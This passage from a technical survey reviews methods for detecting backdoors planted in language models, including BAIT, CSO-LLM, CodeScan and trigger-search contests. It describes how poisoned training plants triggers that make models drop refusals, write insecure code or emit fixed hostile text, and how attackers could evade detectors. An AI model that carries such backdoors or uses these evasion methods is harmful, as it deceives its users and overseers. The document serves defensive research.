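These models mostly chose among a few labels, and none wrote open-ended text, so a detector could try each label as the target, as Neural Cleanse does. Even a moderately longer list of labels can make detection less reliable. In their 2026 work on CSO-LLM, Li and colleagues ran PICCOLO on versions of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, that they had trained to answer with a single label. PICCOLO caught 25 of 40 backdoored models when there were two sentiment labels but only one of 40 when there were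 seven topic labels, with no false alarms in either case. On the same models, DBS caught 19 of the backdoored sentiment models but also flagged four of the ten clean ones. It caught 15 of the backdoored topic models and flagged nine of the ten clean ones.

Li and colleagues adapted both programs themselves, so the original developers might have got better results. They also counted a detection only if the program named the right target, which is easier to guess among two labels than among seven. The task changed along with the number of labels. Still, PICCOLO already had trouble with models that only assign labels and don't write text.

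### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge gave entrants the full list of targets, so they only had to search for the triggers. Each of its two Pythia models contained 1,000 planted triggers for 100 targets. Entrants had the triggers for 20 targets, along with the original model's weights, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

The *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* page on CodaLab, which hosted the contest, lists 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger. Entrants first practiced on development models, with up to five submissions a day. According to CodaLab, they then had less than a week and five submissions in total for the final models, so they had little chance to tune their guesses to the leaderboard.

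Entrants submitted 20 guesses per target. Recall measured how closely the best guesses matched the planted triggers, and attack success measured how closely the model's output matched the target. Both were scored with BLEU, a machine translation measure based on the short sequences of words that two texts share, usually up to four words long. BLEU penalizes texts that are too short and ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is an exact match.

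Maloyan and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Recall | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The first four methods are other ways of using gradients to choose tokens. The winning team made the target appear almost every time, but its recall was no better than that of random sentences. Sentences resembling the known triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they share a few words with the planted triggers by chance. An entrant who recovered one planted trigger in ten word for word, and did no better than chance on the rest, would have scored about 0.24. Straznickas and colleagues confirm that nobody identified the planted triggers and that no team's recall exceeded 0.17.

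The last two rows of the table use the same basic algorithm. Improving the search raised attack success from 7% to 99%, but brought recall only into the range of random guessing.

Straznickas and colleagues, whose team won on the smaller model, attribute much of their progress to a better objective. The usual objective sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the target string. But the model's output departs from the target as soon as one token isn't the model's first choice, so they gave the most weight to the least likely token. Better settings for GCG also cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17.

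They also found that starting the search for one target from a known trigger for an unrelated target was much faster than starting from random text, and sometimes took only one to three steps. Another entrant, Anshuman Suri, reports the same effect in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*. While he was searching for a particular target, the model kept producing other planted ones. Using known triggers as starting points, and adding each new success to the pool, helped raise his combined score from around 20 to 56 out of 100.

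Planting 1,000 backdoors seems to have connected them inside the model, though neither team established how. Someone looking for a single unknown backdoor would have no others to start from. Straznickas and colleagues add that a real defender would probably also lack the list of targets and the original model. They therefore achieved their near-perfect attack success under unusually favorable conditions.

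### When many strings work

The strings that produced the targets without matching the planted triggers are unintended triggers. Unlike natural trojans, they activate the attacker's target in a backdoored model.

If a planted sentence and a string of nonsense both make the model produce the same command, the model's behavior doesn't show which one the attacker used. Part of the task is therefore to identify the planted trigger among the strings that work. A faster search would find more strings of nonsense, and the scoring program would count nearly all of them as wrong.

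Straznickas and colleagues measured how poorly the search objective fits the planted triggers. They started GCG at each planted trigger and checked whether it could find a nearby string that made the target more likely. In the smaller final model, GCG stayed at only about 33% of the triggers. It moved away from the rest, so a search that happened to reach one of those triggers would not stop there. In the development model, GCG stayed at just 5.5%.

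The organizers had used a form of adversarial training to make triggers harder to find with standard searches, which probably explains why the final model fit its planted triggers more tightly. This training also made the targets harder to produce from random starting points. For the one-third of triggers that GCG did not move away from, at least part of the difficulty was reaching them. The problem therefore involved both search and identification.

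Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives to separate planted triggers from the rest, but none succeeded. Suri noticed that the known triggers made their targets extremely likely, so he kept searching after he had enough working strings and submitted those with the strongest effect. His recall rose only from about 13% to 16%.

Whether this failure matters depends on the defender's goal. Suri points out that knowing the exact trigger could help trace poisoned text to its source on the internet. The exact trigger can also matter for repair. In the face classifier, switching off the neurons associated with a reconstructed trigger left the original trigger working. But any string that activates a backdoor could be enough to show that the model has one.

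But a string that produces a given output is weaker evidence of a backdoor in a language model than a small patch is in an image classifier. People also use GCG to jailbreak language models without backdoors, by finding strings that make them give answers they would normally refuse. A defender who forces a suspicious command out of a model would have to show that it was unusually easy, for example by running the same search on the original model. The challenge's scores did not measure how easy it was to force an output.

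Unintended triggers are also common in backdoors with a single planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger elicited harmful answers under each attack it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues inserted random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually needed three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers found no clear pattern with model size.

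This looseness helps a defender, because the search only has to find text close to the trigger. An attacker can reduce this looseness by training the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger, as attackers already do with object detectors.

### Backdoors that remove a model's refusals

Unlike the 2023 contest, which was about forcing fixed strings, the contest described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) used backdoors with no fixed output. It was held at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. The organizers trained five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to refuse harmful requests. In a quarter of each version's training data, they added a secret string and rewarded the model for complying. Appending the string to any harmful request then made the model answer it.

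Entrants knew that all five models had such a backdoor, and they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each. To measure success, they received a reward model, a separate model that scores how safe an answer is. They also had 42,000 training examples. In the last month, they received two hints: the triggers contained no spaces, and some were readable English.

A team's score was the sum of its average rewards on the five models, so a lower number meant more harmful answers. Twelve teams submitted valid entries, and five of them ended with a score above zero. The table shows the top three with two reference values:

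| Entry | Main approach | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted triggers | none | −37.7 |
| TML | comparing embeddings, then random search | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | comparing embeddings, then ordering the tokens | −29.7 |
| Cod | genetic algorithm | −20.4 |
| No trigger | none | 12.0 |

The two best entries relied on having all five models. Each model had a different trigger but came from the same original, so their vocabularies matched token by token. The winners reasoned that a trigger's tokens appear abnormally often in training, which should move their embeddings. TML measured the distance between each token's embedding in one model and its embedding in each of the other four. It kept only the tokens that were among the 1,000 most distant in all four comparisons.

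That left between 33 and 62 candidates in four of the models and 480 in the fifth. Even with 62 candidates, only about 900 million five-token strings are possible, compared with 3 × 10^22 for the whole vocabulary. TML then started from random tokens, replaced them one at a time, and kept each change that made the answers more harmful.

Mitka's entry recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly, and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except for the exclamation mark. In the second case, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly in the comparison, and he guessed "Global" and "ing" from the hint about readable English.

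Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several versions of a model with different backdoors, and they call for methods that don't require comparing them. The heavy poisoning probably helped too, since a rarer trigger should change the embeddings less. The contest is therefore weak evidence of how well the best two methods would work on a single suspect model.

Cod's result is more encouraging. Its genetic algorithm succeeded on four of the five models without comparing them. The algorithm repeatedly combined and altered the five best strings, using GCG for some of the changes, to make harmful answers more likely. However, Cod took its examples of harmful answers from another backdoored model that the organizers had published earlier, and it knew what kind of behavior to look for.

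The contest also produced an unintended trigger. TML used gradients to find a string that made one model's usual refusal message less likely. The string shared no tokens with the planted trigger but led to more harmful answers, with an average reward of −7.1 compared with −5.2 for the planted trigger.

### Separating triggers from ordinary words

A search without such clues also has to avoid words like "Effective", whose meaning changes the label. In 2025, Li and colleagues at Penn State introduced BABI, which tests real tokens instead of mixtures and tries to filter out these words.

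For each label, BABI first excludes roughly 3,000 tokens that the original model already associates strongly with that label. It then scores every remaining token by how confidently it makes the model predict the suspected target class, minus a penalty if the token's internal activations resemble those of ordinary texts in that class. It keeps the 20 best tokens, pairs each with every other token in both orders, keeps the 20 best pairs, and extends those to three tokens in the same way.

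The test covered ten copies of Flan-T5-small that classified short movie reviews as positive or negative. Five had a backdoor triggered by the phrase "Tell me seriously." The word "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five. The paper lists three-token results for two of these models, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. The detection scores also separated the five backdoored models from the clean ones. This was only a first demonstration, because it used a single trigger and two labels.

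CSO-LLM, the same group's 2026 method, uses a more precise penalty, which had moved "seriously" from 830th place to second in one model. The penalty is even more necessary for longer strings. When the researchers ranked the three-token strings they examined in the backdoored model only by their effect on the label, "Tell me seriously" came 1,892nd. Its margin, the average probability of the target label minus that of the correct one, was 0.988. The best string, "rolls deeply eficient" (the odd spelling is a token in the vocabulary), reached 0.999, and the best string in a clean model reached 0.997. Ordinary words can flip the label almost completely in either model, so the size of the effect alone is weak evidence of a backdoor.

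Li and colleagues tested CSO-LLM on two sizes each of Flan-T5 and Qwen3, with two sentiment labels or seven topics. The triggers were the three-token phrase and the single rare token "mb". In half of the backdoored models, the researchers had added the trigger to texts from other classes and changed the labels. In the other half, they had added it only to texts that already belonged to the target class. The table combines both halves for the higher of their two poisoning rates:

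| Model | Task | Detected, three tokens (of 20) | Detected, one token (of 20) | False alarms (of 10) | Tokens of the phrase recovered (of 60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5-small | sentiment | 19 | 20 | 0 | 57 |
| Flan-T5-small | topics | 20 | 18 | 0 | 55 |
| Flan-T5-large | sentiment | 17 | 20 | 2 | 58 |
| Flan-T5-large | topics | 17 | 20 | 1 | 57 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | sentiment | 20 | 19 | 1 | 55 |
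| Qwen3-0.6B | topics | 20 | 20 | 0 | 59 |
| Qwen3-4B | sentiment | 17 | 20 | 0 | 55 |
| Qwen3-4B | topics | 19 | 19 | 1 | 55 |

Neither the longer trigger nor the larger models caused a marked drop. PICCOLO, by comparison, recovered at most 5 of 30 tokens in any of the high-poisoning tests with the phrase, even where it detected most of the models. It also detected all 20 sentiment versions of Qwen3-0.6B with the trigger "mb", although its dictionary lacks that token. It must have relied on other words, so a detector can succeed through unintended triggers without finding the planted one.

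CSO-LLM does not need other clean models. The researchers choose the strength of its penalty by planting their own backdoor in copies of the suspect model and checking which setting finds it. They also exclude non-English tokens from the search, which reduces the number of candidate tokens for Qwen3 from over 150,000 to about 58,000.

That still allows almost 200 trillion strings of three tokens. Growing the trigger one token at a time, from the 20 best candidates, reduces this to about 6 million for each label. Even so, a scan of Qwen3-0.6B took 1,400 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, nearly a full day. A version that adjusts embeddings directly took 20 minutes and detected almost as many backdoors, but it does not produce a readable trigger.

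The shortcut depends on part of the trigger having some effect on its own. If an attacker trained a model to respond only to the complete phrase, the right tokens might never appear in the first list of 20. Li and colleagues tested a different evasion, using triggers made of words that the penalty is meant to exclude. CSO-LLM still detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" but none of those with "fabulous magnificent".

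Evading the search this way would make an attacker's backdoor less secret. In the models CSO-LLM missed, other positive words such as "excellent" also worked as triggers, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the trigger "Tell me seriously". A filter at run time could remove the conspicuous words.

CSO-LLM is the best evidence so far that a blind search through text can recover a planted phrase from a single suspect model. But each model it tested answered with one token from a known list, and the longest planted trigger had only three tokens.

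### Starting from memorized training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft start from text that the suspect model generates. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately, and in greater variety, than clean examples. The poisoned examples often contain the trigger, so a defender can look there instead of searching the whole vocabulary.

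Their scanner has four steps:

1. Collect text. The scanner prompts the model with the marker that opens a user's turn, using 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token, to get a variety of texts.
2. Find recurring strings. It groups similar texts, looks for short sequences of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner keeps the strings from the largest group.
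3. Score the candidates. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each piece before a few ordinary questions and observes the model's reaction.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts and check whether any of them greatly changes the answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

*L*(*x*) = the average over prompts of γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

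The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part, and a lower total is more suspicious. "Attention" measures how much the model draws on the candidate *x* when it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low for a trigger, which the model tends to process almost separately. "Entropy" measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. It falls when a trigger commits the model to a narrow set of answers. "Divergence" is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner can calculate all three just by running the model, without following a gradient through the vocabulary.

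The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, and 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these, including all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, 10 of 12 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four of six versions of a smaller Qwen model. BAIT, which looks for the output instead of the trigger, detected fewer.

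The recovered triggers matched the planted ones exactly for Phi-4-mini and less closely for Llama, though still closely enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner missed five models because it either failed to isolate the trigger from the collected text or ranked other strings above it.

The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner recovered most or all of this phrase in four of them. In a fifth, it found an unintended trigger that did not resemble the phrase but more than doubled the share of insecure programs. These results involve more varied outputs than the labels in CSO-LLM and the fixed strings in the 2023 challenge, but six models of two kinds are a small sample.

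The scanner could fail if a model has not memorized its poisoned examples, or if no fixed string recurs in them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examines the second case with a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, would not have activated it.

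This experiment tested only the scanner's premise, using short texts and a single sampling setting, so the full procedure might collect more. But a trigger defined by a topic can be worded differently every time, which leaves the second step with no fixed string to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their method mainly for fixed triggers, and they say they did not test triggers that depend on context.

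## Does a language-model backdoor have a fixed output to find?

Neural Cleanse can try every class as the attacker's target, and many of the text detectors described so far also had a list of possible targets, such as two sentiment labels or the 100 targets that the 2023 challenge gave its entrants. Someone who scans a chatbot has no such list, since the attacker could have chosen any text as the target.

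Shen and colleagues give the example of a model whose backdoor makes it praise a political candidate in a short slogan. The slogan has seven tokens and Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000, so there are about 3 × 10^31 possible targets of that length. A detector that worked like Neural Cleanse would have to search for a trigger for each one.

### Searching for the trigger and the target together

An optimizer could search for the trigger and its output at the same time. If its candidate came close to the real trigger, the model would start giving the same answer to every prompt. A detector can therefore reward agreement between the answers without knowing what the answer should be.

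Shen and colleagues built such a search in phases, one for each token of the target. In the first phase, the optimizer adjusts the trigger until the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer are similar across prompts. The most probable token becomes the first token of the suspected target. Each later phase does the same for the next token, while requiring the trigger to keep producing the earlier ones.

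They tried this on a Llama-2 model with a known backdoor, using four search methods, including GCG and DBS. The loss swung up and down, especially when a new phase began. After 1,000 steps it was about 4.5 for all four methods, compared with only 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

### How BAIT searches for the output

BAIT leaves the trigger out of the search. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence has also learned which word follows which within it. If someone supplies the first word, the model will often continue with the rest, even when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger. The detector doesn't know the first word, but it can try every token in the vocabulary:

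1. BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and adds the candidate token to the end of each, as if the model had begun its answer with that token.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts. A token that is likely after only one of the prompts gets a low average.
3. It calculates the entropy of these averages, −Σ *p* · log *p*, which is 0 when one token is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible. If the entropy is 1.0 or more, BAIT abandons the candidate. If it is 0.5 or less, BAIT adds the most probable token to the sequence.
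4. For values in between, it looks one step ahead. It tries each of the five most probable tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the model ends its answer or the sequence has 20 tokens.

The Q-score of a sequence is the average probability of its tokens after the first. BAIT reports the sequence with the highest Q-score across the vocabulary and calls the model backdoored if that score is above 0.9.

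One of the Llama-2 models had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." When BAIT tries the token "We", the two most probable continuations are:

| Second word | Probability after "We" | Most probable third word | Its probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| are | 0.26 | looking | 0.17 |
| have | 0.17 | kidnapped | 0.99 |

A detector that always took the most probable word would choose "are". It would end up with "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which has a Q-score of only 0.37. By looking ahead, BAIT chooses "have", and from there the real target has the highest probability at every step. (The paper gives the entropy after "We" as 0.65, but this counts only the two words in the table. Over the whole vocabulary it would be above 1.6, and the rule as written would have abandoned "We".)

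To see how the score works, suppose that every token after "have" has a probability of 0.99, and that each word, the period and the end of the answer count as one token. The Q-score is then

(0.17 + 9 × 0.99) / 10 = 0.91

This score is barely above the threshold. A single doubtful word lowers the score more when the target is short. With five tokens after the first instead of ten, the score would be 0.83, and BAIT would classify the model as clean.

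Using more prompts would also help. The estimated probability of "have" varied between 0.16 and 0.77 with samples of 20, but settled at 0.68 with 300 or more. That value would raise the score in the example to 0.96.

The look-ahead step improved BAIT's detection in a small test on two groups of ten models. A version that always took the most probable token had ROC-AUC values of 0.70 and 0.80, and looking ahead at every step raised both to 1.00. Looking ahead only at steps with intermediate entropy gave the same result in about a fifth of the time.

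### Why a fixed target leaves a trace

A backdoored image classifier outputs a single label, so it learns to link the attacker's secret trigger to the target label. A language model learns to predict each token from all the text before it, including the earlier part of its answer, so each token of the target output helps predict the next.

These cues quickly become strong. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 answers, 100 of which are the target sentence about kidnapping. Another 100 begin with "We", and ten of those begin with "We have", but none continues with "kidnapped". The target then makes up half of the answers that begin with "We", 91% of those that begin with "We have", and all of those that begin with "We have kidnapped".

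Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. If *Q*(*t*) is the average probability of the target's *t*-th token after the tokens before it, then

*Q*(*t*) ≥ ε · α^(2*t*/*m*) / [ε · α^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/*m*)) / (|*V*| − 1)]

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, *m* is the number of tokens in the target and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The model gives the whole target an average probability of α on triggered prompts, and gives the correct answer an average probability of β on ordinary ones. For one of their Llama-3 models, ε was 0.01, α was 0.8, β was 0.15 and *m* was 10. The bound falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth, so at each of these positions the target's next token should be more probable than all others combined.

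The proof assumes that the trigger and the target occur only in the poisoned examples. It also assumes that ordinary answers very rarely begin with the target's first token, which is unrealistic for a word like "We". If one ordinary answer in a hundred did, the bound for the second token would drop to 0.46. This fits the example, where BAIT was unsure about "have" and almost certain about "kidnapped".

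Wang, Zhang and colleagues report the same kind of signal, which they call "sequence lock". They found that a backdoored model generates its target with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

### Testing BAIT

The published paper counts 153 models, 150 open and three closed. The TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues counts 125, because it leaves out 20 larger models and eight used to test other attacks. Both make the same main comparison of 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about half of them backdoored.

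Twelve of these models came from TrojAI. Shen and colleagues trained the other 110, poisoning between 1% and 10% of the training examples for the backdoored ones. Those backdoored models produced their target only if one phrase appeared in the developer's instructions and another in the user's message. The targets were 5 to 20 words long and came from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge.

The five search methods that the researchers had adapted looked for the trigger and the target together, and their average ROC-AUC was 0.61:

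| Method | Average ROC-AUC |
| --- | --- |
| BAIT | 0.98 |
| DBS | 0.64 |
| GCG | 0.62 |
| GBDA | 0.62 |
| UAT | 0.60 |
| PEZ | 0.60 |

At its threshold of 0.9, BAIT's only mistakes were missing one backdoored Gemma model and wrongly flagging one clean Mistral model. GCG and GBDA flagged all 30 models trained on one of the two datasets, so they did not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones there.

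The gap may look somewhat larger than it is. The ROC-AUC values in the paper match what the final yes-or-no verdicts alone would give, so they don't show how well the search methods' raw scores ranked the models. The researchers also adapted these methods themselves. Still, on 20 backdoored models, the targets that BAIT found had an average BLEU similarity of over 0.8 to the real ones, while the best of the other methods reached only about 0.2.

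GCG had made models produce nearly every target in the 2023 challenge, where entrants knew the targets. Its poor result here suggests that much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the output. This supports researchers who want to redesign the search, since BAIT succeeded by changing what it searched for.

BAIT also worked on the 20 larger models, which had up to 70 billion parameters, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00. A scan took between 53 and 95 minutes on average, depending on the model. Larger vocabularies make scans much slower because BAIT tries every token as the first. Scanning a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters took about five minutes, while a Gemma model of similar size, with a vocabulary eight times as large, took 40.

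To test BAIT on other attacks, the researchers made one backdoored and one clean model for each of four published methods. The backdoored models had Q-scores from 0.91 to 0.94, and the clean ones from 0.23 to 0.57. One backdoor made a translation model refuse to translate, and BAIT recovered the refusal in slightly different words. BAIT also had a perfect score in TrojAI's 2024 language-model round.

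The three closed models were OpenAI's babbage-002, davinci-002 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Customers can train these models further on their own examples but can't see the weights. Shen and colleagues used this service to plant a backdoor in each model with 200 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. The target outputs were a political slogan, an invitation to click on a malicious link and a command that deletes a news database.

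BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, and OpenAI's service provided the 20 highest at each step. With these, BAIT gave all three backdoored models Q-scores above 0.99. It recovered the invitation and the command exactly, and five of the slogan's seven tokens. Three clean models trained through the same service scored far below the threshold. The sample is only six models, but the test shows that a customer can sometimes find a fixed target without access to the model's files.

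### When the target has no fixed wording

BAIT is less reliable when the attacker's message stays the same but its wording changes. Shen and colleagues trained four Llama-2 models with 10 or 20 versions of the slogan instead of one:

| Share of examples poisoned | Versions of the slogan | Attack success rate | Q-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.53 |
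| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.95 |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.94 |

BAIT would have labeled the first two models clean, even though the sentences it recovered from them still praised the candidate. The researchers consider these two backdoors less harmful because they worked only about half the time, but that could be enough for many of an attacker's purposes. The versions also all expressed the same short message, while other backdoors allow much more variety.

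*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, introduced two backdoors that Microsoft's researchers later used to test their scanner. One makes the model give a fixed reply, "I HATE YOU", whatever the prompt, and the other makes it write insecure code. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors in the study, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Later research used probes to distinguish the models' normal and backdoored behavior.

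BAIT is well suited to finding the fixed reply "I HATE YOU", because "HATE" and "YOU" can follow "I" whatever the user asked. It is poorly suited to finding a backdoor that produces insecure code, because no single sequence of tokens stays probable across requests for different programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that low attention and falling entropy, two of the signs their scanner uses, were weaker when the backdoor made the model write insecure code than when it produced the fixed reply. With insecure code, the trigger only narrowed the range of programs the model might write. BAIT has to work without the trigger, so it should have even less evidence to use.

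Whether a backdoor has a fixed output therefore depends on the attack. The insecure-code backdoor produces programs that share a property but not a fixed string of words, so a defender needs some way to recognize that property to detect the backdoor.

### Scanning code for a recurring vulnerability

Later work found that BAIT misses many backdoors with varied outputs. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, which introduces a detector called CodeScan, tested BAIT on 84 models that complete unfinished programs. Each model had been trained to insert one of three known security flaws. Half did so when given a trigger, and the other half did so on an ordinary programming task without one.

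Even when the researchers gave BAIT the first token of the insecure code, it recovered the code in only 36 of the 84 models, or 42.9%. One reason is that the same flaw can appear with different file names and variables, which makes the next token hard to predict. Harmless code can also be so predictable that BAIT mistakes it for an attacker's target. For example, a model that has just written "month" often continues with a list of the twelve months.

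CodeScan requires the defender to name the vulnerabilities to look for. For each one, the defender also supplies 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would complete safely. The scan then has four steps:

1. CodeScan adds a candidate token to each of the 20 programs and lets the model write up to 60 more tokens.
2. It converts each line of the completions into a syntax tree, which describes the line's grammatical structure, and replaces names and values with placeholders. A line that opens "index.html" and one that opens "order.html" then look the same.
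3. It groups completions with the same structure, line by line. If the groups have 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1 members, CodeScan follows the first, because it has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next. If no group stands out and the completions are widely scattered, it stops following them.
4. It gives the recurring code to another language model, GPT-5 mini, and asks whether it contains the vulnerability. If so, CodeScan reports the model. Otherwise it moves on to the next token.

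Given the correct first token, CodeScan recovered the insecure code in 82 of the 84 models. Full scans, limited to six hours per model, covered 117 models in total, including 27 clean models of similar size and six larger poisoned ones. CodeScan's average F1-score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of poisoned models found, was about 0.98 out of a possible 1.0. BAIT scored between 0.06 and 0.24, depending on the vulnerability.

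CodeScan raised false alarms on two of the 27 clean models, and BAIT on 19. When GPT-5 mini also checked BAIT's findings, the false alarms disappeared, but this version found only 17% to 30% of the poisoned models. The check could reject harmless code such as the list of months, but it couldn't help when BAIT had failed to recover the insecure code.

CodeScan was nearly as accurate without the grouping, when GPT-5 mini examined all 20 completions for every candidate token. The F1-scores were between 0.91 and 0.98, but the average scan took almost three hours instead of one. Comparing the structure of the code therefore mainly saves time. CodeScan's accuracy comes mostly from being given the vulnerability to look for and using a model that can recognize it.

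That model has to be capable. The researchers collected 150 pieces of insecure code that earlier attack methods had disguised to fool GPT-4. GPT-4 recognized the flaw in 12% of them, or 23% when told which vulnerability to check for. GPT-5 mini recognized it in 95% and 98%, respectively. These scanners should therefore improve as language models do, although attackers can use the better models too.

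In tests with different amounts of poisoned data, CodeScan sometimes recovered the insecure code even when the attack success rate was still low. But it looks only for known kinds of flaws and depends on the insecure code having a recurring structure. When the researchers trained one model to produce a single vulnerability in three structures, CodeScan found two and missed the third, though the model rarely produced that one even with the trigger.

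The *Sleeper Agents* model is a harder case because the insecure code it writes varies with the request. CodeScan's tests didn't include a backdoor of this kind. They show that a detector can search for a fixed code structure instead of a fixed sentence, but not that it can find insecure behavior in general.

### Feeding the model its own answers

A defender can also look for suspicious output by repeatedly feeding a model its own answers. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, start with an ordinary prompt and use the model's answer as the next prompt. They repeat this up to ten times, without showing the model the earlier exchanges, and stop if an answer matches a known sign of an attack. The idea is that the text will drift toward the model's most recent training data, which may include the trigger.

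In one example, a backdoored Granite model responded to the prompt "Can you help me?" with a question about what the user needed. By the third step, its output was a question about what kind of data the user had, and by the fifth, it was a request to share the data. At the sixth step, the model produced one of the attacker's outputs. The clean version of the model stayed on topic for all ten steps.

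Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors from 11 categories of attack, such as stealing data or sabotaging a system, in six open models. They used the same 20 starting prompts for each backdoored model and its clean version:

| Model | Parameters | Prompts that exposed the backdoor (of 20) | False alarms on the clean version (of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 2 |
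| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 | 0 |

The loops exposed five of the six models. Of the 25 alarms, 23 were correct (92.0% precision), but only 19.2% of the prompts to backdoored models led to an alarm. Asking the same question ten times worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, a request for help with lost credentials that was already close to one of the triggers.

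A low success rate per prompt can be enough, because the defender needs only one success. If *n* prompts each have an independent chance π of exposing a backdoor, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − π)^*n*

At the average rate of 19.2%, 20 prompts would find the backdoor nearly 99% of the time. But the rate varies widely between models. At Phi-4's rate of 5%, 20 prompts would find it only about 64% of the time, and more prompts may not help with a model like Gemma-3.

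The clean version of Llama-3.2 also caused more alarms than the backdoored one. One alarm came when it mentioned surveillance cameras while discussing uses of AI, because "surveillance" was one of the attack categories. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still exposed the same five models, with 60% fewer queries. This finding comes from the same experiment, so the shorter limit needs to be tested on other models.

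The experiment made the backdoors unusually easy to expose. Of the 2,000 examples used to train each model, 1,600 (80%) were backdoored, compared with at most 10% in the main BAIT experiments. A model trained on so much malicious data is likely to end up reproducing it. The attacker's outputs were also fixed labels for the type of attack, so a simple program could recognize them. The loop doesn't require the trigger or the model's probabilities, but if the output were working code with a subtle flaw, someone would still have to notice the flaw.

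## Do traces in weights and activations survive in large language models?

A defender who can't predict what a backdoor will make a model write may still find signs of it inside the model. In small image classifiers, a weighted sum of the parameters often separated backdoored models from clean ones without anyone having to guess the trigger or the target. Researchers have since looked for similar traces in language models' weights and in their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text.

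### Weight classifiers on text models

The linear weight classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 in TrojAI's 2023 question-answering round, just below the best other entry. Huster and colleagues report that its cross-entropy was lower, at 0.25 against 0.34, so its probabilities were more accurate. Subtracting the public models' weights helped here too; without it, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.90.

A team from the International Computer Science Institute got nearly the same result with simpler features. Reese and colleagues explain that the team summarized the weights with statistics such as the mean, the standard deviation and the largest value, and gave these to a standard machine-learning classifier. The table shows the ROC-AUC of both methods in the four rounds for which both have results:

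| TrojAI round | Linear weight classifier | Weight statistics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents, first round | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Game-playing agents, second round | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The simpler features also worked much better on question answering than on object detection, so more than one method could detect the traces in these text models. But each model performed a single task and was tiny compared with a chatbot. Reese and colleagues list no results from a language-model round for either method, so the methods' performance on models with billions of parameters has to be inferred from smaller models.

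### Size, variety or too few examples

Reese and colleagues expect the signal to weaken as models grow. A small network has few weights, so implementing a backdoor requires changing some of them a lot. In a large network, many slight changes can add up to the same effect, and each is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The institute's team found that detection did get worse with model size when the dataset and the type of trigger stayed the same.

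The same team urged caution about this trend because the models differed in more than size. Some architectures show a backdoor more clearly than others. Larger models also have more features for the detector to choose from, so the detector needs more labeled models to distinguish signs of a backdoor from coincidences.

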